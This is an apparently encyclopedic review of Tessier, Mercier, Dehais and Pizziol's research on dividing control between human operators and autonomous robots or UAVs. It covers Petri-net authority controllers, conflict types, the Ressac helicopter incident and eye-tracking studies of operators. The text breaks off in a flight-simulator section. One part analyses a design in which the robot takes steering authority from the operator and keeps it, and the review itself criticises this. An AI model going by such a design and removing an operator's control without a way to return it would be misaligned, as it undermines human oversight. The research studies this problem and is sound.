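# Catherine Tessier's research on authority sharing between human operators and autonomous UAVs

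## Why did Tessier's group study authority instead of levels of autonomy?

Authority sharing, a research topic in robotics and human factors, concerns how a human operator and a vehicle's onboard software divide control, and how that division should change when a mission stops going to plan. Catherine Tessier was already a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA in Toulouse when she and her co-authors took up the topic in 2008. She worked on it with Stéphane Mercier, also of ONERA, and Frédéric Dehais, who led the human factors team at the aerospace institute ISAE. Sergio Pizziol joined them later. Tessier earned her doctorate in 1988 and also taught part-time at ISAE. The CCNE, France's national ethics committee, describes her more recent research as the modelling of ethical reasoning, and lists her as ONERA's research integrity and ethics officer and a member of the defence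 ministry's ethics committee.

The group began with an operator who supervises a vehicle from a distance. Because the link between them may drop at any time, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) required in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* that the vehicle be able to plan and finish the mission alone. They also required that, while the link holds, the operator be free to step in at any stage, either to correct a mistake or because she prefers another course. Both can then act at once, and if the autopilot of an uninhabited air vehicle (UAV) and its operator steer in different directions, the result may be an accident. For their own trials, the group planned to use a small ground vehicle that would look for fires around a factory. The expected hazards included link failures, lost satellite positioning and faulty sensors.

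### Autonomy as a relation

When a remotely piloted military aircraft loses its link, it follows a preset procedure, such as flying a triangular pattern until fuel runs low and then returning to base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Nothing on board assesses the situation. This fits the definition of automation that Tessier and Dehais (2012) give in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, which is a step-by-step sequence that replaces a routine manual job. An agent, the group's term for either the human or the software, has decision autonomy if it assesses the situation, plans, and chooses what to do. Tessier and Dehais give the cruise missile as an example of a machine that flies to its target without a pilot but is only automatic, because people made all the choices before launch. The JAPCC, a military centre for air power, also classes the missile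 as automatic, for much the same reason.

Following Castelfranchi and Falcone, the group treats autonomy as a relation, in which agent X is autonomous with respect to agent Y about goal G, rather than as a property of the machine alone. A UAV might be autonomous with respect to its operator about avoiding obstacles, but not about which building to photograph. Full autonomy is the limiting case in which the relation exists but no one acts on it.

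Tessier and Dehais do not think that case is practical. Algorithms cope only with what their designers foresaw, some decisions (in military operations, for example) must stay with a person, and the operator must be able to take over from the software. In *Premières pistes pour l'autonomie adaptative sans niveaux* ("first steps towards adaptive autonomy without levels"), Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) also cite work by Goodrich and colleagues in which a vehicle's performance fell quickly once its operator neglected it.

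So someone has to decide, during the mission, how much the machine does by itself. Tessier and Dehais distinguish three initiative modes by who makes that decision.

In adaptive autonomy, the machine sets its own level of autonomy. Its onboard software determines when to ask for help and when to carry on. Designers can define its behaviour closely for known tasks and situations, and it may react faster than a person would. But an operator who sees the vehicle doing something wrong cannot take over at will, because she can interact with it only in the ways the designers expected her to need. In adjustable autonomy, the operator alone sets the level. She can analyse the situation, anticipate trouble and step in early, but performance drops when she reacts too slowly or wrongly.

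Mixed initiative lets both the human and the machine change the arrangement. Tessier and Dehais think it is the best of the three approaches if tuned properly, but they had reservations about how others had built it. Sellner and colleagues, working on a simulated space assembly task, gave each job to the robot or the operator according to statistics on which did it better. Tessier's group thought these statistics were too weak a basis for missions that cannot tolerate errors, because they combine very different situations. Schurr and colleagues built a model in which people and software hand decisions to each other and compare them to reveal inconsistencies, but they did not say who should have priority when the two disagree.

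In 2008 the group called its project "adaptive autonomy", but the operator could intervene at any time, which makes it mixed initiative under the 2012 definitions.

### The case against level scales, and for them

Much of the earlier literature varied a machine's autonomy by moving it up and down a scale. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The scale's ten levels run from an operator who does everything to a computer that does everything alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) later applied levels separately to four stages of work: taking in information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system could then have a high level of automation for one stage and a low level for another.

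The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, instead measures how autonomous a system is on a particular mission, based on the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the system's independence from humans.

Against scales that prescribe who does what, Tessier and Dehais list four objections:

- Within a given level, the roles of the human and the machine cannot change.
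- The number of levels is limited, so the framework is rigid and cannot match the variety of situations in a mission.
- The scales come with no rules for switching levels.
- They are either very general and abstract or specific to one system.

*Premières pistes*, a paper from October 2008, illustrates the first two objections with a hypothetical example. A ground vehicle is driving itself to a point A when its ultrasound sensors detect an obstacle. It replans, warns the operator and starts to go round. The operator, whose video camera has a longer range, sees more obstacles further on and takes manual control to pass on the other side. For a moment both are trying to control the heading. The software predicts no danger on the new heading, so it revises its plan to let the operator drive while it continues to display navigation information and handle side tasks. If the link then fails, the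 vehicle can resume driving from a plan that is already up to date. It is hard to say which of ten levels of autonomy the vehicle occupies at any point in this example, because only one task changed hands.

Mercier and colleagues also object to ranking levels by rising autonomy. A vehicle that can analyse and decide at a "high level" may lose a basic function to a fault, and it then needs its operator as much as a lower-rated vehicle does. They criticise the opposite extreme, allocating every task separately, because it ignores the wider context. They object to ALFUS because it weights tasks by judgement and combines many unlike measures into a total that is hard to interpret.

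Most people who defended levels of autonomy had different purposes from Tessier's group. Huang, Messina and Albus, in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that as unmanned systems spread, buyers and builders need standard definitions and metrics to specify and evaluate them. A companion abstract by Huang, Messina and colleagues, *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, adds that such measures must "serve many audiences", including army generals. A named level is easier to teach and to write into a requirement than a map of who controls each sensor. Levels have also been useful to experimenters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared ways of dividing work between human and computer on a dynamic control task, at a time when researchers were proposing intermediate levels to keep operators involved.

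Fixed levels of autonomy may also be easier to certify, and the group's own reasoning partly supports this. Mercier and colleagues doubted that learning agents suited critical systems, because it is hard to validate what they will do in unexpected situations. A vehicle that reassigns control during a mission raises some of the same concern, while one with five fixed levels has five arrangements to check, plus the switches between them.

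Levels don't have to be rigid either. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley allows the level for a given task to shift over time "as needs dictate". This answers much of the second objection but much less of the third, because someone must still decide, by some test, when the level needs to change.

Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan explaining in 2018 that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". If so, the group was partly criticizing his 1978 scale for failing at something he had not intended it to do, though the criticism still applies to designers who used it that way. Others also wanted an alternative to levels of autonomy, and the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012) proposed a framework to replace them.

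### The operator as last resort

The group had another complaint, which applies however many levels a scale has. In the slides for their May 2008 talk, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais wrote that researchers always treated the human operator as "a perfect solution, whereas she/he is fallible". In most of the studies they reviewed, the machine accepted the operator's commands without evaluating them. Tessier and Dehais later called an operator treated this way the "infallible resort". When the software gets stuck, it hands over to a person, and the designers assume that she is attentive and well informed and that her actions will help.

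How well informed the operator is depends on her situation awareness, which is her understanding of what the vehicle is doing and will do next. At a distance, she has to build that understanding from a screen. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* describes how adding autonomy and making it more reliable lowers operators' situation awareness and makes them less likely to manage a manual takeover when one is needed. Operators are therefore least able to serve as a last resort in the systems that need them least often. Endsley still treats levels of automation as one of the main design tools, so accepting this half of the group's diagnosis doesn't require giving up levels.

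The operator also has at least some idea of the machine's capacities and possible next states, but Tessier and Dehais observe that the machine seldom has any model of the operator's. They found a few exceptions, such as robots with models of the tasks their operators could perform, and some newer work that fed eye-tracking or physiological data into the machine's reasoning. The group's ground-robot trials later provided evidence that an operator can completely miss a change of plan.

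Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, preferred "authority" to "autonomy" so that they could consider the human and the artificial agent in the same way. Autonomy may be a relation between two agents, but designers adjust only the machine's autonomy, and nobody asks how autonomous the operator should be. Authority is one agent's power to control a given resource relative to another agent, where a resource can be anything a plan needs or produces, from a sensor to a goal. Either agent can gain or lose authority.

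They use airliners as an example. An autopilot in vertical speed mode has authority over the flight control surfaces, and the crew take over that authority when they disconnect it. But nobody has authority if the autopilot has disconnected itself and the crew, who are not flying, have not noticed. A scale that runs from "the human does it" to "the machine does it" cannot represent this last case.

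As part of the change from levels of autonomy to authority, the group wanted a system in which the operator, the software or both could take the initiative. It also wanted an objective, application-independent test for transferring authority, and software with some model of the operator's tasks and state.

The group used Petri nets to describe changes of control exactly. A Petri net is a diagram made of places (circles, each standing for a possible state), transitions (bars, each standing for a change) and tokens, which sit in places and show the current state. Suppose a camera has two places, "free" and "in use", with a transition "take" leading from the first to the second and another, "release", leading back. While the token is in "free", "take" can fire, removing that token and putting one in "in use". "Release" cannot fire yet, because a transition can fire only when every place that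 feeds it holds a token. In one of the group's 2010 nets, each place stands for a state of authority between two agents over one resource.

The question behind this apparatus dates from the May 2008 paper: "why, when and how should an agent take the initiative?" Mercier and colleagues suggested some possible occasions. In one, the environment has changed and the vehicle's plan needs updating. In the other two, the agent would be reacting to the operator's inputs, which may be inconsistent with procedures and safety constraints or may conflict with the current goals.

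## How does the controller decide who controls what, and when control changes hands?

By 2010 the group had concluded that control of a resource should change hands when a conflict has made the current plan unworkable and the planner can't find another under the existing division of authority. The fullest account is Mercier, Tessier and Dehais's 2010 journal article *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot* ("detecting and resolving authority conflicts in a human-robot system"). Its running example is a ground robot that drives itself to a waypoint. An operator who has no direct view of the robot supervises it from a screen and can steer it with a joystick.

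### Four functions on board

The robot's onboard software has four parts:

- The planner works out how to reach the mission's goals within its constraints. Its plans can include tasks for the operator as well as for the robot.
- The supervisor carries out the plan. It starts and stops algorithms and sends orders to the motors.
- Situation tracking estimates the current state of the whole system from sensors and communications, and predicts future states. This includes the operator's state, which an eye-tracker might help to estimate.
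- The authority controller checks the plan for conflicts and works with the planner to remove them.

The planner sends the plan to the supervisor and a simplified version, the resource graph, to the authority controller. The graph shows which resources depend on others. Situation tracking updates it by marking resources as present or absent, for example when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. If a change produces a conflict, the authority controller requests a new plan and alerts the supervisor.

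The design that Mercier and colleagues presented in May 2008 had only three functions: planning, situation assessment and authority sharing. Situation assessment found conflicts and passed them on. In the 2010 version, it only reports what has changed, and the authority controller finds the conflicts.

### From a plan to a resource graph

An automated planner has a library of task descriptions. Each one lists the preconditions that must hold before the task can start and the effects, which are what the task adds to or removes from the state of the world. Mercier and colleagues illustrate this with JSHOP2, a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones.

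Their description of automatic navigation has two blanks, one for the destination and one for the robot. Apart from checks that both blanks contain the right kind of thing, the preconditions are that the robot has position information and enough energy to get there, that the steering is available, and that the robot is respecting its safety distance. The effects are to delete the robot's old position and record that it is now at the destination.

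A finished plan is an ordered list of such tasks with the blanks filled in. The list doesn't show how tasks depend on each other, so the group recovers those links by comparing the task descriptions. If a precondition *p* of task B matches an effect of an earlier task A, B depends on A through *p*. For example, an earlier task that acquires a satellite fix might have the effect "position information available". Navigation has this as a precondition, so the graph links the two tasks.

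In the small graph for the drive to the waypoint, the goal depends on the navigation task, which depends on position information, energy, steering and safety distance. Safety distance is a constraint, not equipment, but the graph treats it the same way as the battery. If any of the four disappears during the drive, so do the navigation task and the goal. The graph covers only the agents' current goals, so its size grows in proportion to the number of tasks in the current plan.

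The model represents each resource with a copy of the same generic Petri net. Some tokens never move and record fixed properties, such as whether several tasks can use the resource at once (shareable) and whether one agent can take it from another (pre-emptable). The steering, for example, is pre-emptable but not shareable. Other tokens move to show whether the resource is present and available, and how many users it has.

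Each link in the graph also has its own Petri net, which the group calls an interface. It records how long the dependency lasts. A task may need a resource only to start, so losing it later does no harm. It may need the resource for as long as it runs, as navigation needs position information. Or it may have to keep the resource until it has produced its result. A coloured token in the interface identifies the agent that created the link, so the graph records who requested what.

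To coordinate the nets, the group fuses transitions from different nets. Fused transitions fire together, and only when each could fire in its own net. Navigation therefore can't begin until all four of its resources are free at the same time.

No existing software could run such a collection of nets, so Mercier and colleagues wrote their own tool, MNMS (Multiple Nets Management System), on top of PIPE, an open-source Petri net editor. MNMS can add and remove nets while the others are running, so the graph can change with the plan. It also connects to outside programs such as the planner and the operator's interface. Designers can build a graph from resources and links without drawing the underlying nets.

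### Who may take what

An agent's authority over a resource, relative to the other agent, has three components:

- Access is the right to use the resource to reach a goal, waiting if the other agent has it.
- Pre-emptability is the right to take the resource at once, even from an agent already using it.
- Control guarantee is the assurance that the other agent cannot take the resource away.

Another Petri net represents the authority relation between the two agents over each resource. Fused transitions connect it to the resource, so it determines whose claims on the resource can succeed. Each agent has one of three values: no access, access or pre-emptability. Control guarantee doesn't need a value of its own, because an agent with access has it whenever the other agent lacks pre-emptability. The net has six places, one for each of these states:

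| State (robot / operator) | What it means for the resource |
|---|---|
| No access / Pre-emptability | Only the operator can use it. |
| Access / Pre-emptability | The operator can take it from the robot. The robot has to wait for her to release it. |
| Access / Access | Cooperation: neither can take it from the other, and each waits. |
| Pre-emptability / Pre-emptability | Competition: each can take it from the other, over and over. |
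| Pre-emptability / Access | The robot can take it from the operator. She has to wait for the robot to release it. |
| Pre-emptability / No access | Only the robot can use it. |

Each transition changes one agent's value by one step. When one agent gains, the other loses something, even if the other's value stays the same. For instance, when the robot moves from access to pre-emptability, the operator loses her control guarantee.

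The group describes access as the weakest form of control, pre-emptability as stronger, and control guarantee as the strongest. Its table of properties doesn't quite fit this order, because under Access/Access both agents have a control guarantee but neither has pre-emptability.

Tessier and Dehais later classed every state except Access/Access as a potential conflict, but Access/Access is not necessarily the safest state. If the robot is heading for a wall, an operator with only access has to wait for the robot to release the steering.

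In the steering example the relation starts at Access/Pre-emptability. The robot steers, and the operator can take over whenever she likes.

### Two kinds of conflict

For the controller, a conflict is a state that a resource's Petri net can reach but should not reach when the plan runs normally. Mercier and colleagues went through the reachable states of the generic net and identified two kinds of conflict.

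A destruction conflict occurs when a resource disappears while something is using it, which may happen because of a breakdown, a failed task or a broken constraint. The net then shows the resource as both absent and allocated. A pre-emption conflict occurs when a non-shareable resource has two users at once.

Every resource uses the same net, so the controller can check for these two patterns in any mission. This gives the group the objective, application-independent test it wanted.

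The group had earlier sorted conflicts by who disrupts whose plan. A table in the May 2008 paper by Mercier and colleagues crosses four possible sources of disruption (the operator, the machine, the outside world and the procedures) with the same four as affected parties. One cell covers an operator's order that contradicts the vehicle's plan, and another covers an operator's breach of procedure, deliberate or not. The 2010 scheme is easier to automate because software can detect that a resource is missing without establishing why. The cause may still matter when choosing a response, though, and the coloured tokens record only part of it.

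Neither pattern directly covers the earlier airliner example, in which the autopilot has disconnected itself and nobody is flying. The flight controls would be present but have no users, which is normal for a resource. The controller would detect a problem only if situation tracking also marked the flying task as absent while a goal still depended on it.

The steering example begins with a pre-emption conflict. The robot is driving to its waypoint when the operator moves the joystick. The software adds a manual navigation task to the graph, gives it a goal with an unknown location, and links it to the steering. This creates a conflict because the steering is non-shareable and now has two users.

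### What the controller does about a conflict

The authority controller identifies everything in the graph that depends on the resource in conflict and collects the authority relations for those resources. It then requests a new plan, and the search goes through up to three steps:

1. The planner searches for a plan that keeps the current goals and leaves authority unchanged.
2. If there is no such plan, the planner searches again with changes of authority allowed.
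3. If there is still no plan, the planner produces a reduced one that gives up one or more goals.

While authority stays fixed, it limits what the planner can do. The robot can't take away a resource the operator is using unless it has pre-emptability over that resource, and it must respect any of her sub-goals that it has no authority to change. The planner can still include communication with the operator as an action, such as a cognitive countermeasure, which briefly replaces the display she is fixated on with a message. Tessier and Dehais instead list countermeasures as a separate option alongside replanning and changes of authority, without ordering the three.

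The joystick conflict can be resolved without changing the authority relation, which stays at Access/Pre-emptability. The operator has pre-emptability, so her claim on the steering takes priority and the robot's plan stops working. The planner then looks for a plan that satisfies both her goal and the robot's. One solution is to let her drive, then restart automatic navigation when she releases the joystick.

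The order of the steps somewhat favors the existing division of authority but does little to protect it. Once the planner can change authority, it can do so for the resource in conflict or for any other available resource that would make a plan possible. The published procedure doesn't put any resource off limits. The planner also tries changing authority before dropping a goal, so it could transfer authority from the operator to the robot to save a minor goal.

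In October 2008, Mercier and colleagues proposed that when replanning failed, the choice between constraints, goals and agents should depend on the risks and on which agent could carry out the action reliably. The 2010 procedure includes no such test. It also doesn't settle the separate question of whether a robot should be able to take control from its operator at all.

### The robot takes the steering

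The operator is now driving, and she breaks the safety distance. Situation tracking marks the safety distance as absent while it is still in use as a resource, which is a destruction conflict.

The safety distance has become a goal, but the robot's ordinary navigation task can't restore it because that task has the safety distance as a precondition. The group's solution uses an emergency navigation task to restore it, which needs the steering but not the safety distance.

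Under Access/Pre-emptability, the robot can't take the steering from the operator, so the planner has to change the authority relation. In the published example, this takes two transitions. The robot first gains authority, which changes the relation to Pre-emptability/Pre-emptability. The operator then loses some authority, which changes it to Pre-emptability/Access. The robot can now take the steering and move to a safe distance.

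If the robot gains authority before the operator loses it, the relation passes through the competitive state, in which the operator could take the steering straight back. The reverse order would avoid that, because the relation (written robot/operator) would go from Access/Pre-emptability to Access/Access and then to Pre-emptability/Access. Tessier and Dehais's diagram of the authority net has three gains and three losses for each agent, which are exactly the one-step changes that the six states allow. One of the operator's losses is the first step of this reverse order, from pre-emptability to access while the robot has access.

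The order matters only if something can happen between the two transitions. If the software stalled halfway through the published sequence, the robot and the operator could keep taking the steering from each other. If it stalled halfway through the reverse sequence, the operator would keep the steering and the robot would have to wait, even though her driving caused the emergency. The published order therefore lets the robot act one step sooner but risks a conflict over the steering. Mercier and colleagues don't explain why they chose it. A single transition that changed both agents' authority would avoid the problem, but their net changes one agent's authority at a time.

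Once the robot has restored the safety distance, it releases the steering and the operator drives again, but she doesn't regain her earlier authority. Mercier and colleagues state that the relation remains at Pre-emptability/Access. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010), a shorter workshop paper in English, calls the robot's gain in authority temporary but doesn't give a step that ends it.

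At the start of the drive the operator could take the steering whenever she wanted, but now the robot can take it from her at any moment. If the robot resumes its drive to the waypoint, she has to wait until it releases the steering. This is hard to reconcile with the group's 2008 requirement that she be free to step in at any stage.

On a strict reading of the definitions, the operator's attempt to take over wouldn't count as a pre-emption conflict. The authority net would block her claim, so the steering would still have one user and nothing would prompt the controller to request a new plan.

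It may make sense to leave the robot with more authority for a while, since an operator who has just missed one hazard may miss another. The system then needs a rule for when to return the operator's authority. The group called the criteria for gaining and losing authority "meta-authority" and left them for future experiments.

### What the method takes for granted

The method assumes that the vehicle has a planner, or at least a library of procedures, and that situation tracking reports the state of each resource correctly. If a faulty sensor led situation tracking to mark the safety distance as absent, the robot could take the steering from an operator who was driving safely. The method also assumes that the task descriptions are correct. If the designers left out a constraint, the operator or the robot could break it without causing a conflict in the graph.

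Planning time is another difficulty, because a conflict may require several searches for a plan, and Mercier and colleagues don't report how long a search takes. In the steering example, the robot responds only after the operator has broken the safety distance, so that distance must leave room for both the planning and the manoeuvre. A fixed-wing UAV can't stop while its planner works, as a ground robot often can.

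The software also has to infer the operator's intentions from her inputs alone. In October 2008 Mercier and colleagues expected situation tracking to recognise the procedures she was following and narrow down her likely next actions as she made more inputs. In the steering example her destination is still unknown, so in practice the plan that satisfies "both goals" is to wait until she lets go of the joystick. If she had taken over because she thought the waypoint was dangerous, the robot would start driving there again as soon as she released the controls.

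The steering example illustrated the method and was not a trial result. Mercier and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that further experiments should test whether the robot could adapt its plan after an unexpected takeover, and whether it could take authority when the operator did nothing or dropped out. Their trial of the controller with human operators instead tested a message meant to help the operator understand why the robot was no longer following her commands.

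## What happens when operator and machine lose track of who is in control?

In July 2011, ONERA was flying Ressac, an uninhabited helicopter based on the Yamaha RMax, to test its mission planner. The plan had three phases: fly to waypoint alpha, then beta, then gamma. One pilot sat at the ground control station and another stood in the field. Regulations also required a safety pilot, who could take manual control at any moment. About a dozen more team members were checking the plan or doing other jobs.

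The Ressac helicopter was still flying to waypoint alpha when it began to rain. The safety pilot took over to land it and accidentally flew it over alpha. The onboard software registered that the helicopter had reached the waypoint and moved on to phase 2. When the rain stopped, the safety pilot switched automatic flight back on, and Ressac headed for beta. The people on the ground expected it to go to alpha. *What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2012) reports that the people on the ground began to panic and took the behaviour for a failure. The software was following its plan, but nobody on the team worked out what had happened.

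The software had changed phase because it could not detect the safety pilot's switch. In the emergency manual mode, one of Ressac's five piloting modes, the switch disconnected ONERA's software and the safety pilot flew through the helicopter's original equipment. Ressac was supposed to change phase only in automatic flight, but the software received no signal that automatic flight had ended. The authority controller would not have detected the change either, because its resource graph would not have shown a second user of the controls.

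Pizziol and colleagues modeled the episode as a Petri net, with one half for the software and the other for the humans' procedure. Normally, reaching alpha moves the software's token to phase 2 and sends a message to the ground pilot's screen, which moves the humans' token to phase 2 as well. But the humans' transition also needs a token in the place for automatic flight. That place was empty while the safety pilot was flying, so the message had no effect. By the time automatic flight resumed, the software had already passed alpha and would not send the message again, so the humans' half of the net was stuck in phase 1.

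A person can see the fault because one half is in phase 1 and the other in phase 2. To find faults that way, a program would need a list of every combination of states that makes no sense, which Pizziol and colleagues thought was hardly possible. A blocked transition is easier to look for because it shows up in the structure of the net, whatever the phases mean.

### Hidden transitions

The same paper sorts conflicts into three kinds, with examples in which two agents share control of an aircraft:

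- **Physical:** the agents' goals need more of a resource than there is. One wants to climb at a certain rate and the other wants to turn at a certain rate, but there isn't enough thrust for both.
- **Logical:** the goals contradict each other. The aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent wants to climb to 6,000 while the other wants to descend to 2,000.
- **Knowledge:** the goals agree but the information doesn't. Both agents want to be at 5,000 feet, but one thinks the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other thinks it is at 4,000.

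The Ressac case was a knowledge conflict. The humans and the software had the same goal, which was to fly the plan, but their information about how much of it was done did not match.

The paper's other case, from an MD-88 airliner, was also a knowledge conflict. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to its levelling-off mode and cancelled the armed setting. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode too, and the aircraft climbed through the target. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm," although the autopilot had armed before his last selection stopped it from levelling off.

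Pizziol and colleagues trace the Ressac conflict to a hidden transition, a change of state that one agent makes and the other is not shown. One of their two proposed remedies is to make the decision shared, so that the agent can no longer make the change alone. On Ressac, the software might have had to wait for the ground pilot's confirmation before starting phase 2. This won't work everywhere, since a safety pilot can't wait for the software's agreement in an emergency, and a vehicle that has lost its link can't ask for confirmation.

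The other remedy is to inform the other agent, which is fairly dependable when that agent is software. If ONERA had connected the safety pilot's switch to Ressac's software, the software could have stayed in phase 1 during the manual flight. A human, however, may miss or misread the message. The group represents this with a "pseudo-firing", which leaves it uncertain whether the human has registered the change.

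### A ground robot with a failing battery

The group already had evidence from trials with a ground robot at ISAE of how easily operators miss such messages. The operator sat in a closed room and watched the robot's video on a screen. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target. The operator then took over with a joystick and brought the camera within 1.5 metres of the target to read the short messages on its two sides. The mission took about four minutes.

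While the operator was busy with the target, an experimenter triggered a simulated battery failure and the robot started to return to base. On the screen, the battery icon went from green to orange, the mode indicator flashed twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the mission panel showed the return to base. Operators could still override the robot with the joystick, but it rolled away whenever they let go, and most of them kept taking it back.

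Mercier and colleagues reported in 2010 that 10 of 14 operators wrongly persisted with the target. Dehais, Causse and colleagues wrote in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012) that the experimenters had told participants to let the robot go back immediately if the battery ran low, and had made them practise this once.

In the 2010 paper's eye-tracking results, three of the ten operators who persisted looked at none of the alerts, five looked at one, and two looked at two. The four who understood took between 6 and 35 seconds to do so, and all of them looked at the battery icon and at least one other alert. So most of those who failed had looked at part of the explanation without working out what was happening. Tessier and Dehais later wrote that the operators who persisted had not seen the relevant information, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

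The group attributes the persistence to attentional tunnelling, a focus on one task so narrow that the operator misses alarms and other information. In the 2012 analysis by Dehais and colleagues, operators who persisted spent 95% of their viewing time on the video after the failure, compared with 82% for the others. Their heart rates were about 17 beats a minute above resting, compared with about 3 for the others. Dehais and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason, that people find it hard to drop a goal once committed to it. They acknowledge that with so few participants some of the persistence may have been chance, and that they tested only one kind of failure.

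### Replacing the display

Another alarm may not help an operator who is already ignoring alarms, so the group tried a cognitive countermeasure that briefly replaced the display with a message. The idea came from a flight-simulator study in *GHOST* (2003), by Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron. Nine of 12 pilots turned back from an airfield in bad visibility when a hidden experimenter triggered the countermeasure, compared with none of the 7 who flew without it.

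In the ground-robot version, the countermeasure replaced the video for 4 seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Mercier and colleagues reported that 10 of 12 operators handed back control at once. Of the remaining two, one took 26 seconds and one was still driving after 50. Both said the message had made them aware of the conflict, but they thought they had time to stay near the target before the battery ran out.

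The group published several versions of these results:

| Publication | Persisted without the countermeasure | Handed back control with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues, 2010 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 12, at once |
| Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* | 8 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2012 | 9 of 13 | Not covered |
| Tessier and Dehais, 2012 | 9 of 13 | 9 of 11, at once |

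A note in the 2011 paper accounts for part of the difference. The countermeasure group had 12 members, but the researchers removed one because of an eye-tracker problem. If that person had handed back control at once, then 9 of the remaining 11 did so, and the 2011 figure of 10 presumably includes the operator who took 26 seconds.

None of the papers explains why the other group shrank from 14 to 13 and then 12. Four operators coped in every version, so everyone removed from the count had persisted. One of the ten who persisted in the 2010 results had looked at the battery icon, but the 2012 paper reports that none of its nine had, so that person may have been the first removed. Removing one 23-year-old from the group of 13 would also give the ages published for the group of 12. These are very probably the same trials counted in different ways, so they shouldn't be added together as separate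 experiments. Between 67% and 71% of operators persisted in every version, so the choice of version makes little difference to the result.

The countermeasure seems to have worked. In the 2011 figures, 8 of 12 operators persisted without it, compared with 1 of 11 with it, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Dehais and colleagues say they assigned people to the two groups at random, and the groups had similar heart rates and viewing habits until the failure. But Mercier and colleagues instead describe a first and a second experiment, so it isn't clear how the random assignment worked.

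Which part of the countermeasure made the difference is less clear. According to the 2011 paper, the video disappeared for 1 second, the message replaced it for 3 seconds, and the video then returned with the message on top of it for another 3. The robot also stood still during the countermeasure. No group saw the same message without losing the video, so most of the effect might have come from showing a large, clear message. The best evidence for removing the video comes from the first second, before the message appeared. Nine of the 11 operators looked away from the blank area during that second, eight of them to the battery icon or the mission panel.

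The researchers also sent the countermeasure at the same moment as the battery failure, when the operators were absorbed in the video but hadn't yet ignored an alert. The trial therefore shows that a countermeasure can keep people from missing a failure, but it is weaker evidence that one can help someone who has already missed a failure for half a minute. It also didn't test whether the software can choose the right moment. Mercier and colleagues describe the authority controller sending the message because eye-tracking showed that the operator had missed the alerts, but the controller has no time to detect this if it sends the message together with the alerts.

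Dehais and colleagues recommend countermeasures only in highly hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed, because removing information can itself be dangerous. The danger would be greater with a fixed-wing UAV, which can't stop while its operator has no video. The group did not test the countermeasure on any UAV.

### Detecting attentional tunnelling

To send a countermeasure only when it is needed, the software has to recognise attentional tunnelling as it happens. Pizziol, Dehais and Tessier (2011), in *Towards human operator 'state' assessment*, proposed to do this by combining the operator's gaze and heart rate. Tessier and Dehais describe five measures:

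- the share of time spent looking at the video
- the number of screen areas the operator looks at in a given period
- the number of times her gaze moves between areas
- her heart rate
- how much her heart rate varies

The method uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the operator is very focused" can be partly true. Rules written by experts turn the measures into two scores, Focus and Cardiac Stress, and further rules combine these into a score for attentional tunnelling. The result appears as a green, yellow or red alert level.

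Tessier and Dehais published two cases in which the operator's alert level rose to red during manual driving. It stayed red for operator A, whom the experimenters had labelled as suffering from tunnelling. Operator B noticed the conflict, and B's level fell to yellow about 5 seconds after the conflict ended and to green about 5 seconds later.

Tessier and Dehais say that the calculated level agreed with the observed behaviour in both cases. But both operators were already at red before the battery failed, when the task required them to concentrate on the video. The score distinguished them only after B had solved the problem. A system that sent a countermeasure at every red alert would have interrupted both operators before anything had gone wrong. Two cases are also too few to show how often the method would miss tunnelling or report it falsely.

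Heart rate may be the weaker part of the method. Dehais and colleagues warned in 2011 that it varies a lot between people, responds to emotion and is hard to interpret over short periods, and they found gaze more reliable. Their 2012 analysis has a more promising finding, that the four operators who later coped had been looking at more areas of the screen from the start of the mission. It might therefore be possible to spot vulnerable operators before a failure, but with only four people in that group, the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

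### Three predicted conflicts in a flight simulator

The Ressac analysis explained a conflict after it had happened. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tried to predict conflicts from a system's design. They used a simulator of a crewed twin-engine aircraft, so the results apply to remote operators of UAVs only by analogy.

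The researchers designed an autopilot and modelled it as a Petri net. One token represented the autopilot's state, and another represented what the pilot could know from her own actions and the feedback she had noticed. They distinguished hidden transitions, which give no feedback, from "unseen" ones, whose feedback the pilot misses. They found three automatic transitions that would always block the net if the pilot missed the feedback.

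Ten general aviation pilots, with 55 to 12,000 hours of flying, then met all three situations in a 15-minute flight. They knew something unusual would happen. They had learned the autopilot's logic well enough to recite it, trained for an hour, and practised recovering from each situation.

Soon after take-off, air traffic control told the pilot to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The pilot's aircraft was close to its maximum speed, so the autopilot started climbing to slow it down. One pilot avoided the problem by reducing speed early. Of the nine who encountered it, one solved it and eight climbed too close to the other aircraft. All eight said afterwards that they had noticed nothing, although the results table lists one of them as having detected the conflict.

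A strong wind briefly pushed the aircraft over its speed limit just below the pilot's target altitude, and the autopilot disconnected. The overspeed alarm silenced the disconnection alarm, and the aircraft kept climbing. The pilots only had to press the autopilot button. All ten noticed the problem and seven solved it, but their first useful action came 3 to 37 seconds later.

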